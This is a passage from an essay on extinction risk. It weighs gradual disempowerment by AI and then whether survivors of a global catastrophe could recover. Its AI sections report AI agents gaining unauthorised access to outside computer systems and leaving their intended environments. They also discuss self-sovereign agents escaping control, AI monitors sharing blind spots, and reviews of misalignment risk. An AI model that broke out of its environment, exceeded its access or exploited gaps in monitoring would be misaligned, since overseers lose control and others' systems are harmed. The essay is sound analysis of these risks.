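But a family that owns a field can eat what it grows, whatever the market price. For everyone to starve, people everywhere would also have to lose their land, through sale, taxation or force. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them, but they did not die out, partly because people liked keeping them. A small human population might also survive on land that machines had little use for. The argument therefore supports loss of influence much better than it supports extinction. Loss of influence could still lead to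 extinction, because people without influence could not stop industry from ruining the climate as a side effect.

### Would people notice and respond?

People would notice factories spreading across continents, but they might miss earlier warnings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some of the tests. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

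Companies do respond to some incidents. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents left their intended environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. But a long pause is difficult if rivals keep going, and the Trump administration regards slowing down as dangerous in itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists, among criticisms of Anthropic, its decision to abandon a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

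Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had unusually broad access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

People notice a change more easily when it is slow, and this is the main objection to scenarios of gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and show society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. People decide whether to use an invention as well as whether to create it. They also react to what they expect, just as customers who fear a bank failure can cause one by withdrawing their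 money. Jedlička therefore thinks the prospect of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated the objection that people would notice, and argued that noticing may not be enough. A company that refuses to automate may lose to one that does, and the winner can spend its profits on changing laws and public opinion. A state that supports everyone who loses a job also gains power over them. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely. But conflict could also weaken people's position, since a government facing unrest or war might automate its police and army faster.

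### Does AI still need people?

AI runs on chips that people help make, in buildings that people power, cool and repair. RAND's researchers therefore counted the need to operate without humans among the main obstacles to extinction by AI.

An AI system's need for people protects best against pre-emption, because a system able to plan everyone's death should also foresee that it would break down without them. An indifferent system might ruin the environment without realizing that it needed people, and break down only after it was too late to save them. Gradual disempowerment would remove this need one job at a time, since each owner could save money by replacing workers with machines.

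Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned of "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Such agents might escape their makers' control, but the data centres they rented would still need human staff. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Running mines, chip factories and power stations without people would be far harder. For now, AI's dependence on human workers is a strong objection to scenarios in which humanity suddenly dies out and AI survives.

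### Would AI systems check one another?

Several companies build advanced AI, so one system might expose or block another that threatened people. It might do so even if protecting people weren't one of its goals, provided the threat also endangered its own resources. But competition doesn't reliably protect bystanders, just as two builders competing for the same dune wouldn't protect the butterfly that lives there. Competition is also part of the cause of gradual disempowerment, because it puts companies and states that keep people in charge at a disadvantage.

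Companies already use AI to monitor AI. In Anthropic's larger search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts picked out by an automated scan, more than any human team could have reviewed in that time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend.

These checks are weaker if the models have the same flaws. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their mistakes are independent, only 1 in 1,000 harmful actions will get past all three. If a shared weakness hides 5% of harmful actions from all of them, at least 50 in 1,000 will get through.

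### Low risk, for now

Anthropic's August 2026 report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written.

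This judgement undermines the premise that a present system could kill everyone, but gives much less reason to think future systems will have safe goals. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its assessment that capabilities could change suddenly with scale. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

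METR's conclusion about misalignment is little reassurance about gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if models do exactly what people ask. According to a figure Mowshowitz repeats, Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. People still supervise this work, and it covers only one field at one company, so it is far from a loss of control over an economy.

### What AI researchers think

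*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher might hold this view because of dangers other than extinction, so the result is not an estimate of extinction risk.

UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries. The team asked them what worried them most about AI and concluded that most were not preoccupied with an existential threat. But asking people what worries them most doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is, because someone could think that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still worry more about a harm that is already happening.

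An older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked 2,778 researchers about probabilities in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or equally bad, permanent disempowerment. Because the questions combined these two outcomes, the answers don't show how many researchers expected people to lose control but survive. They also predate today's models.

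Some prominent researchers have since given stronger warnings. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Common Dreams reports that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low but worries about what will happen if AI continues to develop.

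## Would the survivors of a worldwide catastrophe recover?

A nuclear war, a large asteroid, or an AI that attacked governments but ignored remote villages would probably leave some people alive. Humanity would then die out only if the survivors or their descendants failed to sustain a population. If they were likely to fail, an unintended disaster could end the species without killing everyone directly.

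Nobody has a good estimate of how likely a worldwide collapse is to lead to extinction. *Defence in Depth* (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues) leaves the question open. In a 2020 interview, Cotton-Barratt guessed that years of research might put the chance above 10% or below 0.1% (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence*). If a collapse had a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century, chances of 10% and 0.1% would give extinction risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

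### How few people are enough?

A minimum viable population is the smallest one with a stated chance of lasting for a stated time. *Implications of the prevalence and magnitude of sustained declines* (Green, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) requires only that the risk of extinction be "acceptably low", so someone has to choose the risk and the period. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* requires a 99% chance of lasting 100 years with more than 90% of genetic diversity intact. It simulates births, deaths, bad years and inbreeding many times to see how often the population survives.

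Many estimates of how few people could sustain a population come from people planning voyages to other stars, because a crew that travels for centuries cannot recruit newcomers. *World ships* (2020) lists seven such estimates, one as low as 80 to 150 people. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (2018) gives a figure of 98 and compares it with two earlier results. For survivors on Earth, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez (2020) uses a range of 100 to 1,000 in an analysis of whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction.

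| Estimate | People needed | Main reason for the result |
|---|---|---|
| *Computing the minimal crew* | 98 | Strict rules stop relatives from having children together |
| John Moore | 150–180 | Each woman has one partner and a short period in which to have children |
| Rodriguez | 100–1,000 | Enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth |
| Cameron Smith | 14,000–44,000 | The crew should keep as much genetic diversity as possible |

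The lowest figure assumes discipline that survivors of a disaster would be unlikely to show. Even Moore's crew may be too small, since *HERITAGE* (2017) simulated a similar crew and found that it died out after about 470 years on average. Smith's figure is much higher, partly because the question was more demanding and partly because the method multiplied statistics together instead of running repeated simulations.

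The choice of period alone can change the answer a hundredfold. A population with N breeding individuals loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic diversity each generation, so the share left after t generations is:

(1 − 1/(2N))^t

If a generation lasts 25 years, a population needs about 19 breeding individuals to keep 90% of its genetic diversity for 100 years, about 190 for 1,000 years, and about 1,900 for 10,000 years. The total population would have to be larger, because some people have no children and others have many.

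But this formula assumes that the population never grows. If a group of 50 breeding individuals doubled every generation, it would lose only about 2% of its genetic diversity in total, because nearly all the loss happens while the group is small. A small group that grows quickly is therefore in much less genetic danger than a larger one that stays the same size. *Does source population size affect performance in new environments?* also gives 50 as the effective population size below which harmful inbreeding is expected, and *Zoos through the Lens of the IUCN Red List* describes 50 as the traditional minimum population.

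Some groups have grown from very few founders. Rodriguez cites an estimate that 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their numbers grew rapidly despite higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their ancestors lived among much larger populations and could buy food and tools from them. The 27 mutineers and Polynesian companions who landed on Pitcairn in 1790 had less help. By the end of 1800 only one of the fifteen men was still alive, mainly because they had killed each other. The women and children survived, and by 1856 the community had about 190 members.

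Such cases are a biased sample, since founding groups that failed left no descendants to describe what happened. The ecologist Mark Schwartz, reviewing a paper by Pertoldi, *On the brink between extinction and persistence*, objects that stating any such minimum implies a certainty that nobody has. Survival also depends on food and luck, so a group of 50 can outlast a group of 1,000 that starves.

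### The first year

Rodriguez tries to work out what would happen after three disasters that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the world's people. The last two also destroy much of the infrastructure and cool the climate. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, but several parts of the analysis took only an hour or two, and Rodriguez calls it a first step.

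At first, survivors would live on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. The more people a disaster killed, the longer this food would last. Rodriguez estimates that four billion survivors would use it up within months or a year, while 800 million could live on it for one to ten years, even if the disaster had destroyed 55% of it. For 800,000 people, it would last until it spoiled. These estimates assume that people would eat the most perishable food first, which might not happen if they were fighting over it.

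Sociologists have found that people mostly help each other after earthquakes and floods. But those people expect outside help, and survivors of a worldwide disaster could not expect any. Rodriguez expects armed groups to seize food and let others starve until there was enough for those who remained, when fighting would become more dangerous than sharing. That is plausible for a fight over food, but feuds can outlast the shortage that started them, as happened among the men on Pitcairn. Even so, such fighting seems unlikely to reach every continent once planes and ships had stopped.

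Unattended nuclear reactors might also melt down. Rodriguez compares the area contaminated by the 1986 Chernobyl disaster with the area of Australia, which has one reactor. An accident on that scale would affect at most about 2% of the country, and only a fraction of that land would be deadly.

### The first decade

Stored food would give survivors time to learn to farm, fish or hunt, but these skills are harder to learn than they look. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic in the 1840s, in a region where Inuit families raised children. In Australia, the explorers Burke and Wills ate nardoo, a plant that slowly depletes the body's vitamin B1 unless it is prepared properly, which local people knew how to do.

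But many survivors would already know how to farm. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. If a disaster killed 99.99% of people at random, 100,000 to 200,000 of these farmers would survive. Other survivors could learn from them or from books. Rodriguez found that a popular survival handbook contains nearly all the facts that would have saved the lost explorers, or close substitutes. Survivors would also have knives, matches, rope and plastic sheets, so they would not need to master the hardest skills right away.

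Disasters kill more of some groups than others. A nuclear winter would be hardest on farmers in the north, and seeds and skills from one climate may be useless in another. Much of today's maize is hybrid, and seed saved from a hybrid crop usually gives a poorer harvest. Rodriguez expects petrol to go off after about five years and diesel after about ten, so anyone who relied on a tractor would have to replace it with animals or human labour by then.

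### The first centuries

Suppose that 800,000 survivors lived in groups of ten, spread evenly over the world's land. Each group would have an area about the size of Oxfordshire, with its nearest neighbours some 40 kilometres away. With groups of 100 the distance would be about 140 kilometres, and with groups of 1,000 about 430. Oceans and mountains would keep some groups apart, but roads, rivers and abandoned cities would bring others together. Survivors could also light beacons or repair radios to contact each other.

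Fear of disease might make groups of survivors avoid each other. Rodriguez thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all do so for a generation, because larger communities can divide up their work. Groups could also limit inbreeding without merging. A common rule of thumb in conservation is that one to ten newcomers per generation are enough.

Measles needs several hundred thousand people in contact with each other to keep circulating, so it would probably vanish from small, isolated groups of survivors. But their children would grow up without immunity, and if the disease survived somewhere, a visitor could later start an epidemic among adults and children alike. The dead would include parents and farmers, as happened in the Americas.

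Small groups would also lose skills. In Henrich's model of the Tasmanians, keeping even the easier of two difficult skills takes about 1,700 people who learn from each other, so a group of 1,000 would gradually lose it. Books could slow the loss, and there are at least 230,000 libraries in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, according to the endnotes to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). However, survivors would have to be able to read, and a book on metalwork would be little help to someone who had never seen it done. Losing a skill would be fatal only if people depended on it and had no alternative.

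How long this dangerous period lasted would depend on population growth. If a population of 8,000 grew by 1% a year, it would reach eight million in about 700 years. At 0.04% a year, the average between 10,000 BC and 1700, this would take 17,000 years.

### How pessimistic would you have to be?

Rodriguez considers extinction within a generation "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity dies, very unlikely if 90% die and fairly unlikely if 99.99% die. If n separate groups each have a chance f of dying out, independently of one another, the chance that they all die out is f^n. The table applies this formula to 800,000 survivors.

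| How the survivors live | Chance that each group dies out | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 99% | 92% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Large groups look more dangerous in the table only because it gives groups of 1,000 and 100,000 the same 99% chance of failure. Rodriguez would put the chance at no more than 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for a group of 100,000, but accepts that reasonable people might choose 99% for the larger group.

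The assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others' is the weak point here, as in the last-survivors argument, because a worldwide crop failure could starve every group at once. Rodriguez acknowledges this but finds it hard to think of a disaster that would affect every region equally. Survivors crowded into one part of Australia would be in much more danger, since one drought or war could harm them all.

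The chance of recovery falls quickly as the number of survivors shrinks. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if the disaster leaves buildings and the climate intact. RAND's Vermeer, by contrast, thinks a few thousand people could revive the species. Both could be right, because a few thousand people living together on good farmland would have a far better chance than the same number scattered across six continents.

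### Coal, metal and a second industrial revolution

We have not yet used up the coal that is easiest to reach, though some people worry that survivors could never rebuild an industrial society because the most accessible fuel and ores are gone. According to MacAskill's endnotes, coal that can be mined from the surface held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, more than the roughly 7,400 exajoules supplied by all the fossil fuels that people burned between 1800 and 1980. One American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, holds about 24 exajoules, more than half of what the whole world used between 1800 and 1850.

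But the coal is unevenly distributed, and people are still burning it. Surface mines produce roughly 40% of the world's coal, which supplies around 160 exajoules a year. At that rate, the surface reserves would last about 120 years from 2010. A Happier World, which made a video based on MacAskill's chapter, gives this depletion as another reason to close coal plants. Survivors might have other options, since Brazil and Argentina began to industrialise mainly with hydropower, oil and gas, but steel and cement are difficult to make without coal or another source of equally intense heat.

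Metal might be easier to get than it was the first time. In the interview, Cotton-Barratt points out that survivors would find a lot of refined metal in old machines and buildings. They could melt down a car instead of mining and smelting ore. Much of the iron would rust over the centuries, so a slow recovery would lose some of this advantage.

*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. That allows roughly 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to build complex states and 500 to industrialise. The estimate assumes a good climate and no long delays between stages. Recovery could take much longer, because humans spent most of their history without farming and industry may have begun independently only once. It could also be faster, because survivors would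 start with crops, livestock and the knowledge that engines are possible.

A permanent failure to industrialise again would not be extinction, since people lived without coal or steel for nearly all of human history. That failure would matter to human survival mainly if some later threat required advanced technology to stop it.

### A second disaster

The longer recovery takes, the more likely something else is to go wrong. If super-eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, the chance of at least one in 5,000 years is 25%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are almost certain that the risk of natural extinction is below 1 in 14,000 a year, which could still mean a risk of up to 30% over 5,000 years. Their limit for the genus *Homo* is only 0.6% over the same period. This lower figure is more believable if the survivors are as widespread as our ancestors were, since those ancestors survived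 many natural disasters without modern technology.

Survivors might face dangers that our ancestors did not. The climate could stay warmer for thousands of years because of carbon dioxide already released. If a disease had caused the catastrophe, it might persist in animals. A rebuilt civilisation could also reinvent the same weapons.

If civilisation collapsed once, that would be a reason to expect it to collapse again. In MacAskill's example, you are 90% sure that civilisation is robust, with a 1% chance of collapsing in a given century, and 10% sure that it is fragile, with a 40% chance. The overall chance of collapse is then 4.9%. If civilisation does collapse, you should become 82% sure that it is fragile, and the chance of a second collapse, once people have rebuilt to the same level, rises to 33%. MacAskill notes that more realistic assumptions would produce a smaller change.

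Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), thinks that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but that neither can be ruled out. In a comment on A Happier World's video, Belfield argues that the kind of ethical and political systems that would dominate a recovered world matters more. That is a serious worry, but people could live under terrible governments for a very long time without dying out.

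### Are people still as adaptable as their ancestors?

Humanity now has advantages that no earlier generation had. Its eight billion people are spread across every continent, know what causes disease, and can grow food in places as different as Iceland and Indonesia. Even after losing 99% of its people, the world would have 80 million, about as many as in 2500 BC. But MacAskill credits the researcher Matthew van der Merwe with the warning that a society that shrinks suddenly is not like one that was always small. As an illustration, MacAskill notes that he weighed 20 kilograms as a healthy six-year-old but would die at that weight today.

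Most people no longer produce their own food, and cities need electricity to pump water and keep food cold. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that growing specialisation and dependence on other countries may be weakening resilience. Rodriguez describes an experiment that shows how this can happen. Participants ran imaginary power companies that each supplied ten cities, and some could move spare power between cities. Sharing made it cheaper to meet ordinary demand, so those participants kept smaller reserves, and their companies were 35 times as likely as the others to fail in all ten cities at once.

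Modern economies also have a lot of slack. One commenter on Rodriguez's analysis estimates that farming and energy together make up about 15% of the world economy, and that bare survival requires closer to 5%. A society that stopped making luxuries could move many workers into farming if it still had fuel, spare parts and a government able to organise the work.

This dependence makes a collapse more likely and more deadly, but a village that grows its own food and draws water from a well would lose far less than London or Tokyo. Humanity today is therefore probably more vulnerable than in the past to losing most of its people, but less vulnerable to extinction. That advantage would shrink if the last subsistence farmers moved to cities or came to depend on bought seed and fertiliser.

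### Food without sunlight

The most serious threat common to all survivors would be a long failure of harvests in every region, but some foods need little or no sunlight. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, Jehn, Dingal and colleagues (2024) simulated seaweed farms in a nuclear winter and found that tropical seas would still be warm and bright enough for seaweed to grow. Within 9 to 14 months, the farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs. People could eat only part of this directly because seaweed contains so much iodine, and the rest would go to animal feed and fuel.

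The result assumes that people could build seaweed farms very quickly, which would take ships, rope and factories. That might be impossible on such a scale after a war. But if survivors managed a thousandth of that scale, the seaweed could still supply enough calories for 3.6 million people, although they would need other foods too. David Denkenberger, who directs an organisation that studies food for such disasters, told Rodriguez that he did not expect the population to fall below the viable minimum even in extreme cases.

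### Islands and shelters

Australia and New Zealand are the most promising large refuges from a nuclear winter. By MacAskill's figures, Australian farms produce about six times as many calories as Australians eat, and New Zealand farms produce about four times as many as New Zealanders eat. Output could therefore fall by about 83% in Australia and 75% in New Zealand and still match what people there eat now, if both countries stopped exporting food and people ate the crops that currently feed animals or make fuel.

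In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson (2022) looked for island nations that could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter and compared their other strengths. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best. They examined New Zealand more closely and found that it might struggle without trade because it imports fuel and cannot make many essential parts. They warn that its society could break down quickly even with enough food, though a few thousand people who kept farming and fishing might be enough to save the species.

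An island offers less protection from a disease that spreads before anyone notices it. The philosopher Karim Jebari proposed permanently occupied underground refuges, so that some people would already be isolated when an outbreak began. Beckstead objects that submarines and isolated peoples already provide much of this protection. His objection is strongest for a disease that dies out within months. A submarine crew would run out of food long before a refuge stocked for ten years, and an all-male crew might be unable to repopulate the Earth.
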